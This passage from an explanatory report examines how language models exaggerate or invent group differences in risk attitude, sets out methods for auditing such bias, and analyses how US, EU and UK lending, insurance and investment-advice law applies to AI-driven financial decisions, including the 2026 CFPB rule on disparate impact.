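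People exaggerated too, with an average *g* of 0.44. The models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If both parties are distorted equally, people's guesses made the gap between the parties 1.9 times its actual size, and GPT-4's made it 2.8 times. Because the values varied widely from issue to issue and there were only ten issues, only GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro have averages clearly above people's.

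Part of the apparent exaggeration may come from a difference in the questions. The party members reported their own positions, while the models estimated the position of "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party's official position can be more extreme than its average supporter's, so a model's estimate could be correct and still produce a positive *g*. The people who guessed answered the same question as the models, so their 0.44 is a fairer comparison than zero.

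On a questionnaire about moral values, *g* was lower for five of the six models. GPT-3.5's fell from 1.66 to 0.27 and Llama 3 8B's was negative, while Qwen 2.5's rose from 0.76 to 0.90. A model's *g* on one topic therefore doesn't reliably predict its *g* on another, and these results don't measure how much any model exaggerates differences in risk-taking. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier.

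Jeoung and colleagues tried to reduce stereotyping by explaining the bias to the model, asking for its reasons or having it revise its first answer. They scored how strongly each model associated a party with its most distinctive answer. On the election survey, explaining the bias cut GPT-4's score from 115 to 27 but raised Llama 3 8B's from 11 to 17, so an instruction that works on one model needs to be tested again on others.

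### Stereotypes that people don't hold

If the true gap is zero, the formula gives a believed gap of zero whatever the value of *g*, so it can't describe a difference that exists only in the model's answers. In the bomb task, women and men choose about the same number of boxes, so the auditor should report the model's gap in boxes instead of *g*.

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) looked for invented differences using abstract art and inkblots, which have no established meaning for any group. Some participants wrote down what an image brought to mind. Others predicted what members of a group, such as women or men, would write. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama model did both tasks. The researchers then had a language model guess which group each list of words belonged to.

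The guesses were right 54% of the time for women's and men's own answers, which is close to chance. They were right 75% of the time for people's predictions about women and men, so people expected a difference that hardly existed. They were right 85% of the time for GPT-4o mini's predictions and 90% for Llama's. Zhao and colleagues call the models' pattern "stereotype hallucination", because the predicted differences matched neither real people's answers nor the answers the models gave when playing members of the groups. Training the models on participants' answers didn't remove the pattern.

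The gap between people and models depends partly on which model does the guessing. When Llama guessed, the figures for predictions about women and men were 64% for people and 71% for GPT-4o mini, a much smaller gap. Both models are small and fairly old, but these results, like those of Liu and colleagues, suggest that an audit relying on role-play alone could miss a stereotype.

A model may also reproduce outsiders' view of a group instead of the group's own. In a 2025 study, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found that when models answered as members of some groups, their answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote about themselves. This is plausible for risk attitudes too, since much of the writing about cautious women investors is not by them. Testing it would require women's own answers to a task and men's guesses about how women would answer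 it.

### Why a standardised gap can mislead

Models' answers usually vary less than people's, which inflates *d*. Suppose a model's simulated women make 0.3 more safe choices than its simulated men in the Holt-Laury task, about the same gap as between real women and men. With people's standard deviation of 1.89, *d* is 0.16. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, *d* is 0.6, and the model seems to exaggerate the difference almost fourfold even though its raw gap is accurate.

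The spread is narrow partly because a persona contains only a few facts, so even a model that predicts well gives similar answers for people who share those facts but would answer differently.

Training may narrow the spread further. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that different models cluster in a small part of the human range on identical tasks, and suggested that the training that makes models safe and useful also pushes them towards one style. An individual model's answers can also vary very little. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), five models answered opinion surveys as members of different groups. Llama 3.3 70B gave a single answer a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. It often identified the group's majority opinion, but its spread of answers was further from people's than random guessing would have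 been.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, doesn't solve this. Zhao and colleagues tried four temperatures, and the models' answers remained less varied than people's at each one.

The choice of standard deviation matters just as much. Dividing Foltyn and Olsson's 1.8-point gap by 6.5, the typical standard deviation when GPT-5.2 answers the same message five times, gives 0.28. Because 6.5 measures the noise in one model's replies, this result isn't comparable to a human gender gap, though it is about the size of an ordinary one. Dividing by the hypothetical human standard deviation of 20 points gives 0.09. An audit should therefore report the raw gap, the gap divided by people's standard deviation, and the standard deviation of the model's replies.

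### Prompts, labels and wording

An audit of advice should use prompts that are identical except for the demographic label, ideally based on messages from real users. It should also send each message without a label, to find out which label changes the advice. A version with an irrelevant statement, such as "I am left-handed", would show how much any added detail changes the answer.

The way a prompt states the group can greatly change the result. Lutz and colleagues compared nine kinds of persona prompt drawn from 47 earlier papers. Some addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some asked it to think of such a person, and some used a short interview. The prompts indicated the group with a description, a form-like list of categories or a name such as "Ms. Garcia". When asked in English to think of a Hispanic person and write a self-description, the larger OLMo 2 model wrote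 in another language almost 99% of the time, but it almost never did so when the prompt used a name or an interview.

Names and interviews also produced fewer stereotyped words in all five models. Prompt wording mattered less for multiple-choice questions, which are closer to a risk questionnaire. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, the average distance from people's answers was 0.12 to 0.14 for every kind of prompt, compared with 0.25 for random guessing.

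An audit that signals gender or ethnicity only through names may therefore find less stereotyping than one that uses explicit labels. This could partly explain why *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, which used names, got different results from Foltyn and Olsson. Names can also suggest something unintended. In Lutz and colleagues' experiment, the surname in "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" was meant to suggest a Black American, but a model described him as a history enthusiast from Paris.

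A persona that raises a model's agreement with one group may raise its agreement with another group just as much. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Pathiyan Cherumanal et al., 2025) compared five models' judgments of whether tweets were sexist with those of women and men. Telling GPT-4 that it was female raised its agreement with women from 0.365 to 0.401, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but also raised its agreement with men from 0.325 to 0.360. An auditor who compared the female persona only with women could wrongly conclude that it had moved the model's answers specifically toward women's judgments.

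### How many answers an audit needs

The number of answers depends on the noise in the replies and the smallest gap worth finding. For two labels with the same standard deviation σ, the number needed for each label is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where δ is the true gap. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With σ at 6.5 points, a gap of 1.8 points takes about 205 answers per label. A gap of 0.54 points, the effect Choukhmane and colleagues found for the female label, takes about 2,270. With half that number, the audit would detect it only about half the time.

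Asking for a percentage directly, rather than having a second model extract one from written advice, would reduce the noise only slightly. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated only the extraction step, the typical standard deviation was 1.6 points, which accounts for about 6% of the total variance. Nearly all the rest comes from GPT-5.2 writing different advice each time. OpenAI doesn't let users set the model's temperature to zero, so repeated sampling is unavoidable.

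The answers should come from many different messages. Suppose the label's effect varies between messages with a standard deviation of 3 points. An auditor who sent one message 205 times with each label would measure the gap for that message well, but would estimate the average gap across messages with a standard error of about 3.1 points. Sending 205 different messages once with each label would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points. A smaller number of repeats is still useful for measuring how much the model's answers vary when the message and label stay the same.

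Results also go out of date quickly. The chatbot test that Quartz covered was ten months old when its results appeared. Auditors can publish their prompts and code so that others can rerun the test on each new model.

### People doing the same task

To show that a model exaggerates a human difference, researchers need data from people who did the same task, with the same wording and stakes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models stood in for human participants. In the largest, which covered 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Models overestimated the size of human effects in that experiment and in another that covered 70 survey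 experiments.

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for researchers who want to learn about people. The researchers collect real answers for some of the cases, measure how far the model's answers differ from them, and use that difference to correct the model's answers for the rest. An auditor can use the same data to measure exaggeration. If a model predicts a gap of 12 points between two groups whose actual gap is 7, it exaggerates the gap by 5 points, the same amount a social scientist would subtract.

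The human sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the true gap is *d* = 0.17, as in the Holt-Laury studies, and a model's gap is twice that on the human scale. Even if the researchers knew the model's gap exactly, they would need about 540 women and 540 men for an 80% chance of showing that it is larger than the human one. With 50 of each, the human estimate would be too imprecise to distinguish a model that doubles the gap from one that reproduces it accurately.

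### Before claiming there is no gap

A result may fall short of statistical significance only because the audit was too small. To claim that a label makes no meaningful difference, the auditor should choose in advance the largest gap that would be harmless and then run an equivalence test. In the usual version of this test, the audit passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus and plus that limit.

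One possible limit is half a percentage point of the portfolio's allocation to shares. If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than the alternative, holding half a point less in shares costs about 1% of a lump sum over 40 years. In Choukhmane and colleagues' data, the 90% interval for the label "I am Black" runs from about −0.27 to +0.33 points, which is within the limit. The interval for "I am Asian" is narrowly within it, at −0.46 to +0.14. Both intervals would exceed a limit of a quarter of a point.

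The female label's effect on saving was not statistically significant, but its 90% interval runs from −4.5 to +0.9 percentage points of after-tax pay, so it would fail an equivalence test even with a limit of four points.

Passing an equivalence test takes more answers than detecting a gap as large as the test's limit. With a standard deviation of 6.5 points and no true gap, an audit needs about 2,900 answers per label for an 80% chance of passing if the limit is half a point, or about 720 if the limit is one point.

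## Lending law and differences between borrowers

A US lender can't justify treating women and men differently by showing that the two groups differ. Apart from age, a credit score may not use any protected characteristic as a variable, even one that helps predict repayment. Auditors of lending models therefore don't need a human benchmark like the ones for risk attitude. If two applications differ only in the word "woman" or "man", the decisions should be the same.

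These limits come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, the rules that implement it. At first the Act banned only discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, along with income from public assistance and the use of consumer credit rights. The ban applies to every aspect of a credit transaction, including interest rates and loan sizes, and protects businesses as well as consumers.

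Regulation B applies to creditors, meaning those who regularly take part in credit decisions or in setting the terms. Its bans on discrimination and on discouraging applicants also apply to firms that regularly refer applicants to lenders. A bank that uses a language model to assess loans clearly has to comply. The developer of a general chatbot that answers questions about mortgages probably doesn't, unless the chatbot regularly refers users to lenders.

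*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's latest revision of the regulation, contains separate rules for age. A statistically sound credit score may include age if it doesn't count an older applicant's age against them. The lender must validate the score on its own data and keep checking that it still predicts repayment. Any other system may use age only to judge a specific element of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will last as long as the loan. A general-purpose language model that nobody has validated this way would presumably fall under the stricter rule.

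### Treatment and impact in a lending model

Suppose a lender's model reads a short explanation from each applicant. If it approves an application that begins "I am a man" and refuses an otherwise identical one that begins "I am a woman", that looks like disparate treatment.

Now suppose the model ignores sex but marks down hesitant wording, which women among these applicants use more often. It approves 80% of men and 70% of women, which could be disparate impact. Under the old Regulation B, the lender would have had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful method could reasonably have met it equally well. If leaving out the written explanation cut the gap to two percentage points and predicted repayment equally well, the lender would have struggled to defend the original model.

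### What changed in July 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit. The new text states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides no such test. A neutral practice now breaks the rules only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to help or harm people with a protected characteristic.

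The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applications. Previously, a lender could not make a statement that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected characteristic, and the official commentary extended this to "acts or practices". The ban now covers only words and images directed at applicants or possible applicants. It applies only if the lender knows, or has reason to know, that the statement would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of the characteristic. Decisions about where to open branches or advertise no longer count, and encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging another.

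A chatbot that told a retired customer not to bother applying would still be a problem for the bank, because the new commentary keeps almost exactly that example. The case would be harder if the chatbot suggested that a woman save for another year before seeking a business loan but gave a man the application form, because the suggestion might put her off without making her think that the bank would refuse her. The bank could also argue that it had no reason to know what the model would write, but that argument would be weak if its own tests had already shown the pattern.

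### The arguments over disparate impact

Both sides start from the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and the other characteristics. The CFPB argues that these words concern a lender's reasons, and points out that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer more directly to consequences. Employment law, for example, bans some practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race or sex. The credit law contains no similar phrase.

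Opponents answer that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that Congress modelled the credit law on that decision. The CFPB replies that *Griggs* used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the phrase proves little.

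Section 805(a), another part of the Fair Housing Act, gives opponents a better argument. It covers home loans and has no language about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that the same section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination. The credit law has no such exemption. This is a reasonable distinction, but the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it passed the original section, so the exemption is weak evidence of what the original words meant.

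The history of the credit law also favours the opponents. A Senate report on the 1976 changes stated that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and cited *Griggs*. Congress re-enacted the whole Act that year, so the report concerns the version now in force, although supporters of the new rule object that Congress had written the ban on discrimination two years earlier. The CFPB's stronger reply is that a committee report can't create a kind of liability that the statute leaves out.

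The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will take race or sex into account when designing policies, and that some will avoid new methods altogether. It adds that the liability could burden developers and users of AI models that might expand access to credit. Opponents say the CFPB gave no examples of lenders taking race or sex into account for this reason. They also argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The National Fair Housing Alliance warns that such models can build past discrimination into their predictions.

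The hesitant-wording example shows why the first worry is only partly justified. Leaving out the written explanation would change the method for everyone, and no applicant's sex would affect the decision. But the lender would have chosen the new method partly because of its results for women and men, and the CFPB argues that such choices can raise constitutional problems.

### Two lawsuits

The courts will decide who is right about the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig writes in its guide to the rule, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

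The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. One of them, SolasAI, sells software that detects and reduces bias in credit models, and says it has lost work because of the rule. The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB failed to justify it properly. They also object to the 32-day comment period and dispute the acting director's authority to issue the rule.

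According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the judge, Beryl Howell, to suspend the rule while the case continues. Both sides are seeking a decision without a trial. The plaintiffs' final brief is due on 22 December 2026 and the CFPB's on 12 January 2027. According to the blog, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

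On 29 October, the civil rights group National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed a second suit, this one in Massachusetts, challenging the same main changes to Regulation B. Rouzer (2026) describes the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. The two cases would go to different appeals courts, which could reach different answers.

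Earlier decisions offer limited guidance on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have found that it does, but a higher court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit ruled for the defendants on a disparate-impact claim in August 2026. The Chamber had asked the court to hold that the Act allows no such claims, but the defendants' win doesn't by itself settle that question.

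### Applying the rule to language models

The new rule probably makes little difference if a model changes a credit decision because the prompt contains the word "woman". The CFPB writes that directly considering a protected characteristic when judging an application would typically be disparate treatment. The law firm Cooley also stresses in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that disparate treatment and intentionally using neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics both remain illegal.

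The lender might reply that nobody told the model to use the applicant's sex. This defence would be weak if the lender had put that information in the prompt, but stronger if the applicant had mentioned it in a free-text box, at least until testing showed that it affected decisions. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), which strongly criticises the rule, predicts that claimants will have to prove that lenders intentionally treated them differently. It is uncertain how courts will apply that requirement to a model's unexplained behaviour.

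The rule matters far more when a model responds to an applicant's neighbourhood or way of writing, which can reveal group membership without stating it. A lender may know about the resulting gap without having intended it in the legal sense. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished between acting because of the harm to women and acting in spite of it. If courts apply the same distinction here, a lender could keep a model that it knows disadvantages women, as long as that was not its purpose.

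The table sets out the likely position for a mortgage lender, assuming that the courts accept the CFPB's reading.

| Why the model's decision changes | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| The application says "woman" | Probably disparate treatment | Probably disparate treatment |
| The lender chose a neutral detail in order to exclude women | Disparate treatment by proxy | Disparate treatment by proxy |
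| The model marks down certain wording or neighbourhoods, with no intention to exclude | No violation | Possible disparate impact |

A bank's assistant might assume that a woman dislikes risk and show her only fixed-rate mortgages, while showing a man with the same finances the full range. If she had applied for a loan, this would probably be disparate treatment, even if most women do prefer fixed rates. If she had only asked for information, her claim would be weaker, because most of Regulation B protects people who have requested or received credit. She might have to rely on the rule against discouraging people from applying, but a list of fixed-rate loans doesn't suggest that the bank would refuse her.

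A label-swap audit can reveal the first kind of problem in the table. To find the third, a lender has to compare results for real groups of applicants, often by estimating their race or sex from names and addresses. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm they could still use such estimates to check their compliance. The CFPB declined to add anything to the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Regulation B still gives lenders incentives to test themselves and fix the problems they find, including limits on how some test results can be used against them.

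### Housing law and the states

The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. Disparate-impact claims remain available under it because they rest on the statute and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC notes that repeal would not remove the right to bring a claim.

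The Fair Housing Act covers characteristics including race, sex and family status, but not age or marital status. Under the CFPB's reading, an older applicant may therefore have no federal disparate-impact claim if a mortgage model disadvantages them through a neutral detail. The Act also doesn't cover credit cards, car loans or ordinary personal loans.

State law fills some of these gaps. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of them allow disparate-impact claims. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A national lender may therefore have to keep checking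 its models for disparate impact whatever happens to Regulation B.

Lenders are challenging some of these state rules. Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the trade group has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's regulation. The group argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The CFPB has raised much the same concern.

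The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). That leaves more of the enforcement to states and private claimants, but an applicant who sees only one refusal has little way of knowing how a model treats everyone else.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers and users of credit-scoring systems before anyone has shown that a system discriminates. It classes AI systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Providers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Lenders that use such a system must assess its effects on people's fundamental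 rights.

Whether a system falls within the category depends on its purpose. A bank's model for approving personal loans does, but a general chatbot does not become a credit-scoring system just because someone asks whether they are likely to get a mortgage. The Act as passed in 2024 said these duties would start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

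### Experiments on loan decisions

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Donald Bowen and colleagues took real US mortgage applications, varied the stated race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. At a credit score of 640, the main model approved about 95% of applications from White applicants and less than 80% of otherwise identical ones from Black applicants.

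The researchers estimated that a Black applicant would need a credit score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval and about 30 points higher for the same interest rate. The 120-point figure depends on both the racial gap in approvals and how quickly approvals rise with credit score. If credit scores have little effect on the model's approvals, even a modest racial gap is equivalent to a large number of points.

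An instruction to decide without bias almost eliminated the approval gap and reduced the difference in interest rates. The experiment stated each applicant's race directly, so it doesn't show whether the same instruction would work on gaps caused by neighbourhood or wording.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, a 2023 Anthropic paper, found a different pattern in Claude 2. Across about 70 kinds of hypothetical decision, including loans, the model tended to favour women and non-White people and to disfavour older people. These results are averages that include many decisions unrelated to credit, so they don't contradict the mortgage results. They do show that a model can be biased in either direction, and a lender that favoured women because of their sex would also be breaking the law.

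Both experiments used models that are now well out of date. More recently, Choukhmane and colleagues found that the label "I am Black" had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2's investment advice, but that result can't show how the model would judge a mortgage application.

The loan experiments test judgments of creditworthiness, not of risk attitude. Even a cautious person can default after losing a job. A model that refuses more Black applicants may be overestimating their chance of default without linking race to risk attitude. To test for a stereotype about risk attitude, researchers could ask a bank's AI assistant to choose between a fixed and a variable mortgage for women and men with the same finances.

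## Investment advice rules and the client's own risk tolerance

Financial rules in the US, the EU and the UK require firms that give investment advice to find out how much risk each client wants to take. A firm that uses a model to guess this from the word "woman" may therefore break these rules even where no discrimination law applies.

### What a US adviser must know about a client

Brokers who make recommendations to ordinary US investors must follow Regulation Best Interest, a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the SEC (2022), the broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation could be in the best interest of at least some customers, and that it is in the best interest of the particular customer, given that person's investment profile. A cautious portfolio easily passes the first test because it suits many people, but it can fail the second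 if it doesn't fit the particular customer's profile.

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists nine items in the customer's profile: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer may want cash) and risk tolerance. Sex and ethnicity are not among them. *2111. Suitability*, a rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, lists the same nine items for recommendations that Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover. Age and risk tolerance are fairly recent additions, which FINRA made when Rule 2111 replaced an older rule that listed only four items.

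Investment advisers, who charge for the advice itself, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They must act loyally and give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on brokers' and advisers' duties of care includes marital status in its list of factors to consider. An adviser, unlike a lender scoring credit, has a good reason to use it, since a spouse's income or pension affects how large a loss the household could absorb.

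### Guessing risk tolerance from gender

Each of these lists ends with a catch-all for any other information the customer may disclose, so a firm could argue that a woman who mentions her sex has made it part of her profile. But risk tolerance is a separate item in the profile, and Rule 2111 requires the firm to use "reasonable diligence" to establish it. Gender is a very weak guide to one client's risk tolerance, and the firm could ask the client directly. Once she has answered, a guess based on gender is a poor reason to depart from her answer.

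An adviser may still have good reasons to question a client's stated risk tolerance. Under guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, firms should not rely too heavily on clients' own assessments and should check them against more objective information. But suppose a firm asked every client what they would do if their savings fell by 20%. If it believed men who gave bold answers but discounted the same answers from women, it would still be applying the stereotype. Grossman's guessers did much the same when they gave a person's sex more weight than that person's survey answers.

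The US lists include age, so an adviser may consider it. That doesn't justify every difference in advice by age, because the lists include the client's time horizon separately, and time horizon often provides the information that makes age relevant.

### Suitability in the EU and the UK

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, requires a firm giving personal advice to obtain information about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance. If it can't get that information, it may not make a recommendation. A missing answer about risk therefore doesn't allow the firm's model to substitute an average for women. Under the detailed rules, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

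ESMA applied these duties to AI in a May 2024 statement. It reminded firms that they remain responsible for advice produced with AI, and raised concerns including biased outputs and employees using public chatbots without senior managers' knowledge. The EU's AI Act adds little because its high-risk category includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice as such.

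UK rules on suitability are similar because they come from the same EU law. The FCA also has a broader Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a July 2026 report to the FCA's board, warned that AI could make it harder for firms to keep outcomes fair across groups of customers, particularly where models contain historical bias. A firm that only checked whether its average customer was satisfied could miss a gap between women and men.

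A newer UK regime called "targeted support" lets firms recommend something designed for people with common characteristics, such as savers who hold a lot of cash, without a full assessment of each person. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reported that banks would be able to offer free guidance on pensions and investments from April 2026. Equality law still limits which characteristics a firm can use, so grouping customers by sex is very different from grouping them by the size of their cash savings.

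### The Test-Achats case

Insurers in the EU lost the right to charge women and men different prices, even where sound statistics supported the difference. Directive 2004/113, which bans sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services, generally prohibited sex-based differences in premiums and benefits but let countries opt out. A country could keep different prices if "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk (EU Fundamental Rights Agency, *CJEU*, 2011).

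Belgium used the exception for life insurance. Women live longer on average, so a policy that pays out on death costs less to provide for a woman, while a lifelong pension costs more. According to Lexgo's *The ECJ’s ruling of 1 March 2011* (2011), the Belgian law dated from 21 December 2007, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it the following June. Belgium's Constitutional Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception itself was valid.

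The Council, which represents the member states' governments, argued that women and men might not be in comparable situations because they can present different risks to insurers. The Court did not dispute the statistics. It reasoned that the directive treats women and men as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exception with no end date worked against the directive's aim. The judgment, reproduced in English in the Spanish university blog post *IGUALDAD DE GENERO Y SEGUROS DE COCHE* (2013), holds the exception incompatible with the articles on sex discrimination and equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

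The Court gave insurers until 21 December 2012 to adapt. The law firm HFW notes in *End to gender discrimination* that the judgment came despite almost universal opposition from the governments involved, the Council and the European Commission. Clifford Chance predicted in its *Client briefing on Test-Achats case judgment* (2011) that pricing would change fundamentally in several countries, including the UK, Germany and France.

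An invented example shows why insurers objected. Suppose claims average €600 a year for men and €400 for women, and an insurer has 100 customers of each sex. A single price of €500 covers the claims, but each woman pays €100 more than the average woman claims. If 25 women leave, average claims per remaining customer rise to about €514, and the insurer has to raise the price for everyone. Supporters of the ruling can answer that the old prices also charged many people for risks they didn't present, such as cautious young men who paid more for car insurance because other young men had accidents.

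The judgment is narrower than is often assumed. The Court relied on a goal that EU lawmakers had already chosen, and did not hold that every use of an accurate average for women or men is unlawful. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, went further and argued that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for the habits and circumstances that actually affect risk.

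The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result for workplace pensions in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The employer made women contribute about 15% more than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that the generalisation was true, but held that employment law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man.

The case for using group averages is weaker in investment advice than in insurance. An adviser can ask clients how much risk they want, but an insurer can't find out when a customer will die by asking. Ignoring the average also doesn't make one client pay for another, because giving a woman the high-risk portfolio she asked for doesn't require changing anyone else's.

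### Equal treatment in advice

Test-Achats concerned insurance premiums and benefits, but the directive's general ban on sex discrimination covers services offered to the public, which would ordinarily include financial advice. Separate EU law bans discrimination by race or ethnic origin in services. No equivalent EU-wide law bans age discrimination in services.

In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 bans service providers from treating a customer less favourably because of sex, race or several other characteristics. A firm may be able to justify treating customers differently because of age, but it generally can't justify direct discrimination by sex. Showing that a stereotype is accurate is not a defence. In a 2004 case about British immigration officers at Prague airport, the House of Lords held that the officers had discriminated by questioning Roma travellers more intensively, even though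 Roma were more likely to seek asylum. The law required the officers to treat each traveller as an individual.

A claimant also does not have to prove a hostile motive. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords found that a council had discriminated by letting women swim free at 60 but charging men until 65, even though it was following the state pension ages of the time. A UK firm would therefore gain little by arguing that it never intended its model to respond to gender. Intent does matter a great deal under the 2026 US credit rule.

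It is less clear that a safer portfolio counts as less favourable treatment. A firm could point out that a safer portfolio protects the client better in a crash. That argument is reasonable for a client who has expressed no preference, but weak for one who asked for more risk.

The US has no general federal ban on sex discrimination in investment advice, though federal law does ban racial discrimination in making contracts. Some state laws are broad enough to cover sex discrimination by investment advisers, including California's Unruh Act, which applies to all business establishments.

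### Whether a general chatbot is an adviser

In notes to its survey of young investors, the FCA says ChatGPT and similar tools are outside its remit because general-purpose tools aren't set up to help people with financial advice. It adds that a tool deployed specifically to give such advice would probably fall within its remit. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), a financial services lawyer, disputes this position and tests it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice.

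UK regulation depends on what a business does, and Mills writes that it applies whatever technology the business uses. On that basis, the content of a chatbot's answer should matter more than the tool's purpose. The FCA's distinction also becomes harder to maintain as developers add money-management features, which OpenAI did in 2026. But a firm needs authorisation only if it carries on a regulated activity "by way of business", and nobody has settled how that test applies to a company that sells subscriptions to a general-purpose chatbot that also answers questions about pensions.

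The UK and EU rules also regulate investment advice only if it concerns particular investments. A chatbot that suggests "70% in shares and 30% in bonds" without naming a fund is probably giving generic advice, which needs no authorisation. Foltyn and Olsson found a gender gap in this kind of recommendation, so bringing chatbots under the existing rules might leave much of that gap untouched. Regulation Best Interest also covers recommendations of an investment strategy involving securities, but it binds only brokers and the people who work for them.

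Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to extend regulation or leave things as they are. New guidance or no change looks more likely than a request to extend regulation. In October, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) quoted Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, as ruling out a push for new legislation.

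The FCA has instead asked developers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In an FCA survey, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. A disclaimer would help with that, but a woman reading it wouldn't learn that her answer might have been different if she were a man. In November the FCA also published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer financial AI products that can act for their users.

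Regulated firms complained to Mills that the rules stop them from offering the kind of personalised help that people can already get from a chatbot. According to mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools*, the trade body TISA wants chatbots to warn users and direct them to regulated services.

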